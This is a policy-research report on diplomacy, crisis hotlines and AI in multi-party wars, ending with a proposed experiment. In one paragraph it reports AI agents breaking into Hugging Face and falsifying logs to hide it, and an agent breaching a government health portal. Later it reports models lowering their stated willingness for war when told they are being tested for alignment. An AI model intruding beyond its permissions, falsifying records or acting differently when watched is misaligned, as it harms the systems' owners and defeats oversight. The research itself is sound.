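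Soviet and American forces kept acting while Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged letters. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. Neither leader had a quick way to explain what his forces had done. Khrushchev announced his final acceptance over the radio to save time.

Diplomats had suggested a direct link between Washington and Moscow as early as 1958, without success. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States proposed one on 12 December 1962 and the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines*. It opened that August with teleprinters instead of telephones, because written messages leave a record and give translators time to work. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces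 attacked the American naval ship *Liberty*. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the ship were going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

A hotline shortens only the time it takes to send a message. Officials still have to find out what happened, write the message and agree on a reply. If a message and its reply take half an hour, automated fire can get out of control in that time, as in the four-state example.

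### A line for more than two

The nine nuclear-armed states would need 36 separate hotlines to connect every pair. Nearly a dozen hotlines exist, according to the European Leadership Network's *ELN Policy Fellow Sahil Shah co-authored an op-ed in Foreign Policy magazine*. Even if each one joined a different pair of nuclear-armed states, about two thirds of the pairs would have none.

CATALINK, which the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology is developing, is a proposed crisis line that all the belligerents could share. According to the institute's *About CATALINK*, each leader would have a simple device called the Puck that sends text messages in minutes. A component called the Broker would choose each message's route through the network. The design is open source, so every government could check it for hidden weaknesses. The system would supplement existing hotlines.

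The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) argues for a hotline linking more than two countries because a nuclear crisis today would probably involve more than two nuclear-armed states, while existing hotlines connect only two parties at a time. The difficulty is getting political support. In 2022 the institute wrote that nobody had even attempted a hotline that all nine nuclear-armed states would approve. It reports that Switzerland and Germany have agreed to support the CATALINK project through 2027, but neither has nuclear weapons.

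If A sent one explanation to everybody over a shared line, it couldn't tell B that a strike was an accident and C that it was a warning. But leaders sometimes need to make concessions in private. Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw the missiles from Turkey, and he might not have done so if his allies had been able to see the promise. CATALINK would therefore need private messages too, and A could use those to tell B and C different things.

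### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The newest crisis channel includes only the United States and China. American officials tried to start one at talks in Switzerland in 2024, but the Chinese delegation dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and changed the subject to US export controls. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributes the renewed interest in 2026 to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

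In September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI and a separate channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House wrote "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents". Neither text defines an incident or says when the channel will open. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports a November speech in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described it on 12 November as under development.

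The US and China still have to decide what would trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

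An incident from July 2026 shows how late a warning could arrive. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide it. OpenAI's incident report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July, but the company did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, the US government could have had a working channel to China but no warning to send for a week. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is not part of the US–China channel, so it would have to learn of such a breach some other way.

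The agreement doesn't limit what either country builds and has no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, therefore classes it as a confidence-building measure (a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other) rather than as arms control. A government gives up very little by promising to call, which makes the agreement easier to accept, but it also loses very little if it doesn't call.

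### Unanswered calls and missing parties

In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks. BOL News reports that experts also doubt the existing military channel would work in a fast-moving crisis. One problem is that governments treat a conversation as a favour they can withhold. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that there are few established criteria for when a crisis warrants using a hotline.

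Written messages can help when a government is unwilling to talk, because it can read the other side's explanation without agreeing to a conversation. Governments could also promise in advance to acknowledge every message within, say, ten minutes. They would not have to say anything else, so replying would look less like a concession.

Answering a hotline helps once both sides want to stop fighting. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days, and Indian aircraft and missiles struck deep inside Pakistan. On 10 May the two armies' heads of operations spoke on their hotline and agreed to stop firing within an hour and a half. The line had existed for decades, so its availability alone can't explain the timing, but it gave two governments that were ready to stop a fast way to settle the details.

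The people on a crisis line may also not speak for the forces that are fighting. On 7 February 2018, several hundred pro-government fighters, including Russian mercenaries, advanced on a base near Khasham, in eastern Syria, where American troops were stationed. American officers called the Russian military on the line the two militaries used to keep their aircraft apart. The Russians denied that the attackers were theirs, and nobody on the call could, or would, order them to turn back. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of the attackers.

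A mediator can bring warring parties onto a shared channel. Under the 2022 grain agreement, Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN officials worked together at a centre in Istanbul to inspect ships and track their movements. Russia suspended its participation on 29 October after drones attacked its fleet at Sevastopol, but returned four days later after Turkish mediation. The arrangement ended when Russia withdrew in July 2023. It is probably the best evidence that belligerents can share a working channel during a war, but it covered only one trade, which both sides had reasons to keep open.

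### Rules for encounters

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships harassed each other by steering dangerously close, aiming guns and shining searchlights at each other's bridges. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required the two navies to keep clear of each other, stop simulating attacks and signal their manoeuvres in a common code. It also required them to exchange information about incidents and review the agreement every year.

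The rules did not require the American or Soviet navy to give up a ship or admit an inspector, and each crew could see whether the other complied. They also made violations easier to interpret. Once both navies had promised not to aim guns in peacetime, a captain who saw a gun turn towards his ship had more reason to report it and ask why. But the rules restrained the navies less under pressure. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, when both fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean, Soviet ships still practised attacks on American carriers.

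Encounter rules are easier to extend to many parties than hotlines are, because two crews can follow the same text no matter how many navies have adopted it. Britain and several other NATO members signed their own versions with the Soviet Union in the 1980s. In 2014, 21 navies, including those of the United States, China and Japan, approved a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea.

In a 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre used the 1972 agreement as a precedent for an international agreement on autonomous incidents. Horowitz returns to the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describing a forum where governments would share information about deployed military systems that use machine learning. He suggests building on existing US–China talks about maritime incidents.

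The rules for ships would have to change for drones, because a drone can only respond to signals its makers anticipated, while a captain can ask what a puzzling signal means. At the port, A, B and C could agree on a standard radio code that tells a patrol drone to back off, and on a time limit for its owner to explain any failure to do so. They would also have to decide who is responsible for a drone whose radio has failed. If it is always the owner, each side has a reason to keep its radios working, but C also has a reason to jam A's drones and then complain that they didn't back off.

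Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues for negotiating such an agreement now, because AI is good enough for military use but the forms it will take can still be influenced. But there has been little preparation. Founders Pledge, a charity, gave CNAS $100,000 to study the idea. Its *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop of experts from AI companies, governments and armed forces. One participant believed that the group had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems than anyone had before.

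An incidents agreement would do little between belligerents who are already sinking each other's ships, but it could do more between a belligerent and a neighbour outside the war. After Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, a standing duty to report the drones' planned routes within hours would have given NATO an account to check against its radar records. Russia might have lied, but the allies could have learned more from a false route than from a bare denial. An agreement that keeps a neighbour out of a war also makes the war easier to settle later, because every additional belligerent can veto a settlement.

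### Pledges of human control

Governments can also agree to leave certain decisions to people, which gives diplomats at least as long as those people take to decide. In November 2024, in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Los Angeles Times overstates this by describing it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, points out that the statement refers only to the decision to use the weapons. Either country could still let AI detect an attack, judge its size and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to make the final decision.

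The same words may also differ in meaning. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, surveyed AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States and had to rely partly on technical journals and media reports because the governments' official positions were unclear. Even a clear pledge to keep a person involved can fail in practice. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a US congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that she cited Ukraine as a place where AI has cut decision times from hours to minutes.

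In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed further limits on military AI in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in a US–China dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University since 2019. Sisson wants only people to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control". The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* explains that without one, both countries could use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

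In Jiang's scenario, a defensive program responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before officials can find out what happened. A rule that only people may start an attack might not cover this case, since each side could claim that its program was only responding to one. Jiang also proposes a military hotline on which a government could report that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is useful because a government can honestly give that answer within minutes, long before its engineers know the cause. Neither government has adopted the proposals.

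These measures cover only two countries, and a third could exploit that. An attacker elsewhere could route an AI-run cyberattack on American nuclear command through Chinese computers, and a Chinese denial on the hotline would prove little. In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the treaty methods of the superpower era can work among three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The centre still sees more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field, and has started a project to find measures that Beijing and Washington might both accept.

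Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, has suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports that Geiss thinks a global convention on military AI is unrealistic for now and would like the United States and China to take up the moratorium. The two countries would have to agree on how to detect a crossing inside a secret programme, which is harder than agreeing where the thresholds lie.

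The main objection to all such limits is that a side which breaks them may gain an advantage. Washington and Beijing each worry that restraint would benefit the other, according to *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026). The strength of this objection depends on the decision. A president gains little by letting a machine launch nuclear weapons and may lose control of the country's fate, so a promise not to do so is fairly easy to keep. But a drone commander whose radio links fail gains a lot by letting the drones choose targets. Pledges of human control are therefore most believable for nuclear launch, but machines have replaced people faster in other parts of war.

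### The UN talks and the REAIM summit

The widest talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the number of countries an agreement needs among the factors that determine whether arms control is feasible, and the consensus rule makes that number as high as it can be.

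The parties held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year, and before the conference Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on one. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The talks ended without a binding agreement after four in the morning on 21 November.

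The parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. Government experts will recommend whether it should be binding, so a treaty is possible but not promised. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

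Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, without the countries that object. Campaigners and friendly governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but it helped give the weapon a bad reputation in many countries. In 2025 five members that border Russia (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. If Russia stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, the ban's members would face the same pressure to leave, especially when war seemed near.

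The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits have more modest goals and don't require consensus. The third met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its document contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 countries, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 summit's document.

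The signatories include Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Ukraine and Pakistan. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and Iran did not sign. Ukraine and Pakistan have therefore accepted principles that their respective adversaries, Russia and India, have not. According to RSIS (2026), this was the first REAIM document that neither Washington nor Beijing supported, and it is unclear whether there will be another summit. In a statement reproduced in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China supports the United Nations "in playing its due role" and calls for governance standards based on broad consensus.

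The principles could still help a government that wants better control of its own weapons, even if its enemy has not signed. A clear chain of command lets a ceasefire order reach the right unit. But the principles would not have given any belligerent in the wars of 2025 and 2026 a reason to trust its opponent's software.

### Battlefield circuit breakers

Hotlines and pledges of human control are of little use if the fighting has already escalated by the time officials talk. A battlefield circuit breaker would automatically halt attacks when the fighting passed a set limit. The Belfer Center mentions warning systems that can pause engagements when they detect risk factors. These are the simplest form of circuit breaker, because a government can install one in its own forces without other countries' agreement. A circuit breaker that stopped all sides together would require them to agree on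 the details first.

At the port, the parties might set the limit at 20 launches within ten minutes. Once that limit was reached, strike drones and automatic launchers would stop for six hours, while missile defences kept working. In 2010 a five-second halt was enough for share-trading software to reset, but delegates need hours. The end of the pause matters as much as its length. If the weapons restart automatically, each side will spend the six hours preparing to strike in the first minute after the pause. If they stay off until everyone agrees to restart them, any one party can turn the pause into a ceasefire by refusing. That may be good for peace, but it makes a winning side less willing to sign.

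The parties would also have to decide who can trigger the halt:

- A neutral monitor could count launches with its own sensors, but C could fire 20 cheap drones to save itself whenever A was about to break through.
- Any party could have the right to call a halt. The losing side would call one constantly, so each might get two six-hour halts a month. Three parties could then stop the fighting for at most 36 hours between them.
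- Two parties together could have that right, which would prevent C from abusing it alone but let A and B time every halt to hurt C.

A pause by one state may sometimes be enough to stop escalation. In the reaction model with four states, each of which answers with 40% of the others' combined fire, an exchange that starts at 1 passes 10 in the thirteenth cycle. If one state's breaker then trips and it stops answering, the other three add about 48 in total before their fire dies away. Without the pause, the thirtieth cycle alone would bring 237. But if each state answers with 60%, the remaining three keep escalating until a second state stops. Every state would also prefer another to stop first, because the one that stops takes losses without replying.

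A side that is ahead has a reason to refuse a pause. Suppose A is advancing, and a six-hour halt would let B dig in, which would lose A 0.05 of the port's value. Without the halt, the fighting might escalate out of control during those hours, and A would then lose 0.4. A would expect to gain from the halt only if it thought the chance of such escalation was above one in eight. B would accept the halt however unlikely escalation was, because it benefits from the time to dig in, so A may conclude that B's warnings about escalation are a trick to gain time.

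The two sides could agree on the breaker more easily before the war, when neither knows who will be ahead. If each has an even chance of being the one advancing, the 0.05 it might lose from a halt cancels out the 0.05 it might gain, and the lower risk of escalation makes the breaker worth having for both. Once the war has started and A is ahead, however, A has a reason to disable its breaker. It can do that with a software update that B won't detect until launches pass 20 and A's drones keep coming.

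## Research that would test the claim

No published study appears to have varied both the number of belligerents and the speed of the fighting relative to the talks. Payne changed the models and the scenarios but always had two players. Rivera and colleagues compared five models in a simulated 14-day crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, escalated most. That finding helps in choosing a model but gives little evidence about what happens when more parties join a war and their forces also get faster.

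### What researchers have measured

For *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026 for studies that evaluate AI systems in foreign policy. They worked mostly from titles and abstracts and found 12 such studies. Five concerned real-world decisions, such as advice to commanders or judgements about disputed territory, and seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. A check of 500 rejected records found no studies that had been wrongly excluded. But the five real-world studies they name do not include Payne's nuclear games, published two months before the cut-off, so the total is probably higher than 12, though still small.

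Pozniak and Sania find that these studies heavily simplify diplomacy, lack shared public data and comparable definitions of success, and seldom assess trust or emotion. They also note that simulations rarely measure how long agreements last. This may be the most serious omission for wartime negotiation, because a study that ends when the parties sign cannot show whether they keep the agreement.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) is the closest existing test of whether the number of parties affects the outbreak of war. In each period, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. A player does best by attacking alone and worst by holding back while another attacks. Four language models each played 20 games of every version. War broke out in 65% of games with two players and 81.3% of games with three.

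Part of that increase is expected because one attacker is enough to start a war, and a third player adds another possible attacker. GPT-5 Mini fought in 75% of its two-player games, as expected if each player attacks half the time. Adding a third such player would raise the rate to 87.5% even if nobody became more aggressive. The same calculation for all four models predicts war in about 71% of three-player games, about ten points below the observed rate. The players also seem to have become more aggressive, since 49% of them attacked in the two-player games and 62% in the three-player games.

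The increase ranged from 5 points for GPT-5, which already fought in nearly every game, to 30 points for Anthropic's Sonnet. If each model counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the average increase runs from about −1 to 34 points. Chupilkin also found that public messages cut the rate of war between two players to 42.5%, but he did not test messages with three players, and he never varied speed.

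### An experiment with 36 conditions

A direct test would vary three things at once:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Number of parties | 2, 3, 5 or 7 |
| Military cycles during one exchange of offers | 1, 10 or 1,000 |
| Negotiators | People, people with an AI adviser, or AI systems with authority to sign |

The parties would again divide the revenue of a port. In most games, any majority that returned to war would keep half of the port's value after losses. Equal shares would then be stable with three, five or seven parties, and two parties would also have a deal that both prefer to war. If talks failed, the lack of a stable deal could not be the cause. A smaller set of games, in which a majority keeps 0.8 of the value, could show how negotiators behave when three or more parties have no stable division.

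In each round, the parties exchange messages and offers. Each then chooses a rule for its automated forces: hold fire, respond to attacks on itself, or respond to every hostile act it can see. Software runs the forces for 1, 10 or 1,000 cycles before anyone can change the rule. Occasionally, a fault causes a weapon to fire without orders. Losses change the parties' strength and therefore the terms they will accept.

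The designers could easily build the result into the game by mistake. If every cycle had the same risk of a fault, the fastest games would have 1,000 times as many faults per round as the slowest. The designers should therefore keep the number of faults and the supply of ammunition per round the same at every speed, so that speed changes only how many times the forces can react before a negotiator steps in.

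Players should not know when the game will end. When Chupilkin told two players that there would be exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in war, 60 in the first period.

The choice of negotiators in the war game could follow *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), in which 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. An AI system suggested offers, criticised the players' own offers or traded on their behalf. Access to the AI that traded for them significantly raised a group's total gains. Access to the AI that gave advice did not, because people changed or ignored much of it. Players could decide on every turn whether to use the AI, but in the war game researchers should assign the type of negotiator. They should also use the same AI model as adviser and negotiator, so that any difference in results comes from its authority and not from its ability.

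Researchers could test whether AI negotiators bargain better than people by giving both the same number of military cycles per exchange. Testing whether AI negotiators are fast enough to keep pace with the forces requires a different comparison. If they talk 1,000 times as fast as people, forces that complete 1,000 cycles during a human exchange complete only one during an AI exchange. Researchers could therefore compare people at 1,000 cycles per exchange with AI negotiators at one.

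The experiment would record four outcomes:

- Agreement: the share of games in which every party signs terms that it prefers to fighting. Deals below a party's minimum do not count, or careless negotiators would look successful, as some did in the five-party games by Sarker and colleagues.
- Time to agreement: the number of rounds before everyone signs. A game without a deal after 15 rounds counts as "longer than 15", because leaving it out would remove the hardest cases.
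- Violations: the number of breaches per party during ten further rounds after signing. The software knows which were orders and which were faults, even though the players do not.
- Unintended escalation: the share of rounds in which the fighting exceeds every party's intentions. Each party privately states the highest level it wants before the forces start.

### What would support or refute the claim

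A fall in agreement as the number of parties grows would support only the premise that many parties make deals hard, not the full claim. For example, if each party independently accepts an offer with a probability of 0.9, all of them accept 81% of the time with two parties and 48% with seven.

The claim also requires faster fighting to reduce agreement more when there are more parties. If going from 1 cycle to 1,000 cut the agreement rate from 80% to 70% between two parties, but from 60% to 30% among five, that would support a weaker version of the claim. "Close to intractable" is a much stronger phrase, and researchers should define it before they run any games. One reasonable test is whether seven parties settle most games at the slowest speed but fewer than one in ten at the fastest, with AI negotiators doing little better.

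The claim would be wrong, at least for this game, if seven parties reached deals about as often at the highest speed as at the lowest and kept them equally well. If speed reduced agreement by the same amount for two parties as for seven, fast fighting would be a problem for diplomacy in general, not especially for diplomacy among many belligerents. If human negotiators failed at high speed but AI negotiators succeeded by talking faster, diplomacy would be intractable only where governments refused to delegate it to AI.

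### How many games it would take

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in agreement from 60% to 40%. They accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist, and want an 80% chance (the study's "power") of detecting a real one. The number of games in each condition is:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6))² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

In the normal distribution, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. The remaining figure, 0.5, is the average of the two agreement rates. With 36 conditions, the experiment needs 3,492 games.

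Ninety-seven games are enough to compare one condition with another, but the claim is that speed lowers agreement more among many parties than between two. In the example above, speed lowers agreement by 10 points between two parties and 30 points among five. Detecting that 20-point difference with the same power takes about 161 games in each of the four conditions. Refuting the claim takes even more games. If the true agreement rate is 50% at both speeds, researchers need about 310 games in each condition for an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of ten points or more.

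### People, models or both

Human wargames cannot supply these numbers at their present scale. With one person for each party, 97 games in every condition that involves people would need 9,894 player slots. For the Taiwan crisis game in *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, a large number for this field, but the experts formed only 48 teams. Each comparison therefore had about 24 teams on either side, enough to reliably detect a fall from 70% to 30% but not from 60% to 40%. The human teams showed no significant response to the accuracy of the AI weapon or the training of its crew, but with so few teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

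Other human exercises are smaller. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), RAND researchers describe four runs, each with 10 to 16 participants, of a two-hour exercise about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They are waiting until they have enough runs to analyze trends. All the participants played advisers to the US president, so no one bargained for another government. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) compares one game with AI-enabled vehicles to one without them. Players often used the robotic vehicles as bait, but two games are too few to show how much that mattered.

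AI simulations make it easy to run enough games. The 12 conditions with AI negotiators need 1,164 games, or about 74,000 model calls if each party acts once in each of 15 rounds. But games by the same model are not independent evidence about AI negotiators in general. If results from the same model have a correlation of 0.2, then 100 games divided equally among five models provide about as much information as 21 independent games. Having every model play every condition controls for differences in how warlike the models are overall, but not for differences in how they react to an extra party, so researchers should add models before they add games.

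Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29. Every model's average fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's dropped from 26.83 to 0.06.

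Chupilkin's results suggest that such a shift would affect some conditions more than others and so change the differences between them. The chance of winning was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties were the most important for 12 when it was included. If models give less weight to winning when they treat a game as a likely test, the battlefield may also have less influence on their bargaining, and the experiment would understate the effect of speed. The simplest precaution is to repeat some games with and without an explicit mention of testing, and with the same facts in different words. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt changed the models' decisions.

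A sensible plan would combine the two methods. Models could play all 36 conditions, with one model standing in for each person. People would then play only the four most informative conditions, which pair two or five parties with the slowest or fastest speed. At 161 games per condition, that takes 2,254 people, which is expensive but possible. If the models predicted the human results in those four conditions, their results in the other 32 would deserve more trust.

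### Whether simulated players behave like experts

The best-known comparison with experts gives mixed support to simulation. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and human teams the same 21 possible actions. They found no significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the humans chose 16 of those actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The newer models were therefore no better at imitating the humans. However, the study had only 48 human teams, and a small sample makes real differences harder to detect.

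The simulated discussions were worse than the totals suggest, because players agreed too readily and giving them extreme personalities, such as "pacifist" or "aggressive sociopath", made no significant difference. A peace conference depends on differences between delegates, so a simulation in which the hardliner talks like everyone else could greatly overstate the chance of a deal. The models tested are now at least two years old, and researchers should repeat the test with current ones.

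More recent comparisons use other standards. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both models and people chose more severe actions in the second round of geopolitical simulations than in the first. The increase was moderate for people and varied widely among models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) matches eight simulated actions to categories in a database of real crises and compares the models with governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. Historical crises are a better standard than volunteers in one respect, because the governments had something to lose, but researchers cannot rerun those crises with two more parties.

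### Evidence from theory, history and accidents

Bargaining theorists could examine how offers go out of date. In Robert Powell's 2004 model, two states bargain while they fight, and they learn from both the bargaining and the fighting. A model suited to automated war would add more parties and a delay between an offer and its answer.

Suppose A and B would each lose 0.1 by fighting, and A offers terms in the middle of the bargaining range. Each military cycle then moves A's chance of winning up or down by 0.005 at random. The offer is certain to still be acceptable to both sides after ten cycles, but the chance falls to about 95% after 100 cycles and about 47% after 1,000. This assumes that a fast cycle changes the war as much as a slow one, which may be false. Negotiators could word an offer so that it does not go out of date, for instance by letting each side keep whatever it holds when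 the firing stops. Theorists could work out when such terms help and when they encourage a last-minute offensive.

Historians could compare wars before and after the telegraph. British and American delegates signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December 1814, but their armies fought at New Orleans two weeks later because the news had not arrived. If slow messages do more harm when there are more parties, faster communications should have shortened talks most in wars with many belligerents. Railways and steamships also made armies faster in the same century, so historians would need to measure message times relative to the pace of military operations instead of relying on the date of the first cable. The Correlates of War project, a standard source, lists only 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, fewer than the number of games needed for one condition of the experiment. Historians would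 probably learn more from comparing a few wars in detail than from running a regression on all of them.

Incident records would help researchers estimate figures that modelers now have to assume, such as how often automated forces malfunction and how strongly they respond to one another. RAND suggested learning from past cases in which autonomous systems engaged friendly forces or civilians. A useful precedent is civil aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976.

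A military version should record the system's settings, the time before a person noticed the fault, and what the owner told the other side. It should also record how many hours systems ran without a fault, since a list of accidents alone is not enough to calculate a rate. It would take about 600 days without a fault to show, with 95% confidence, that one side's risk is below the 0.5% a day assumed in the truce example. Several states could reach that total sooner by pooling their records, if their systems and conditions were similar.

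### What earlier reports asked for

RAND made four recommendations in 2020, and the table combines two of them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues criticize developers in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) for testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact with one another. Public research has partly met some of the requests.

| Request | Public work since | Still missing |
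|---|---|---|
| RAND: bring AI into deterrence theory | Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments on automated nuclear threats | Theory for several automated belligerents |
| RAND: assess whether new systems and ways of using them cause escalation | Simulations with AI advisers and leaders | Published tests of systems in service |
| RAND: play more wargames | CSIS's randomised trial; games by Lamparth and colleagues and Smith and colleagues | Enough games with several independent belligerents |
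| Hammond and colleagues: test AI systems together | Games by Sarker and colleagues and Chupilkin | Talks during fighting at different speeds |
| Hammond and colleagues: run more open-ended simulations | Payne's long games, with a fixed menu of actions | Players who can invent terms and form alliances |
| Hammond and colleagues: check simulations against real use | Comparisons with human players and past crises | Comparisons with wartime negotiations |

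Most progress has been on questions that a small team can study with commercial models and invented scenarios. Testing real weapons requires the cooperation of armed forces, which may have run some tests in secret.

### Secrecy, access and misuse

Governments have good reasons to hide the most useful data. A transcript of ceasefire talks reveals what a side was willing to concede, and a fault record shows an enemy how to cause another. Pozniak and Sania add that companies have commercial reasons not to disclose failures. They suggest secure facilities where approved researchers could test systems, and synthetic scenarios that contain no classified facts. Researchers could also use older archives, since a government risks less by releasing messages from a war that ended decades ago.

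An experiment on a commercial model may not be repeatable, because companies can change the model without notice. For this reason, Chupilkin stored the model and provider identifiers with every answer. Researchers can keep an exact copy of a model with downloadable weights, but a belligerent may use a different model or a military version with other safeguards. A study of public models should therefore cover several developers and describe its results as evidence about those models only.

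The findings could also help people who want a war to continue. If seven parties stopped reaching deals once their forces completed more than ten cycles per exchange, a mediator could use that figure to plan a pause, but a belligerent that opposed peace could use it to decide how fast its forces should react. Messages that trick an AI negotiator into a bad deal are more dangerous, because an enemy could copy them word for word.

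Pozniak and Sania generally favour public release, but prefer controlled access for tests that expose weaknesses. Here that would mean publishing the rules of the game, the agreement rates and the effects of pauses, while sharing the successful tricks only with developers and approved reviewers. But A is unlikely to trust an AI mediator just because B's government says it passed a classified test, so a neutral body would need to run the tests with observers from both sides.
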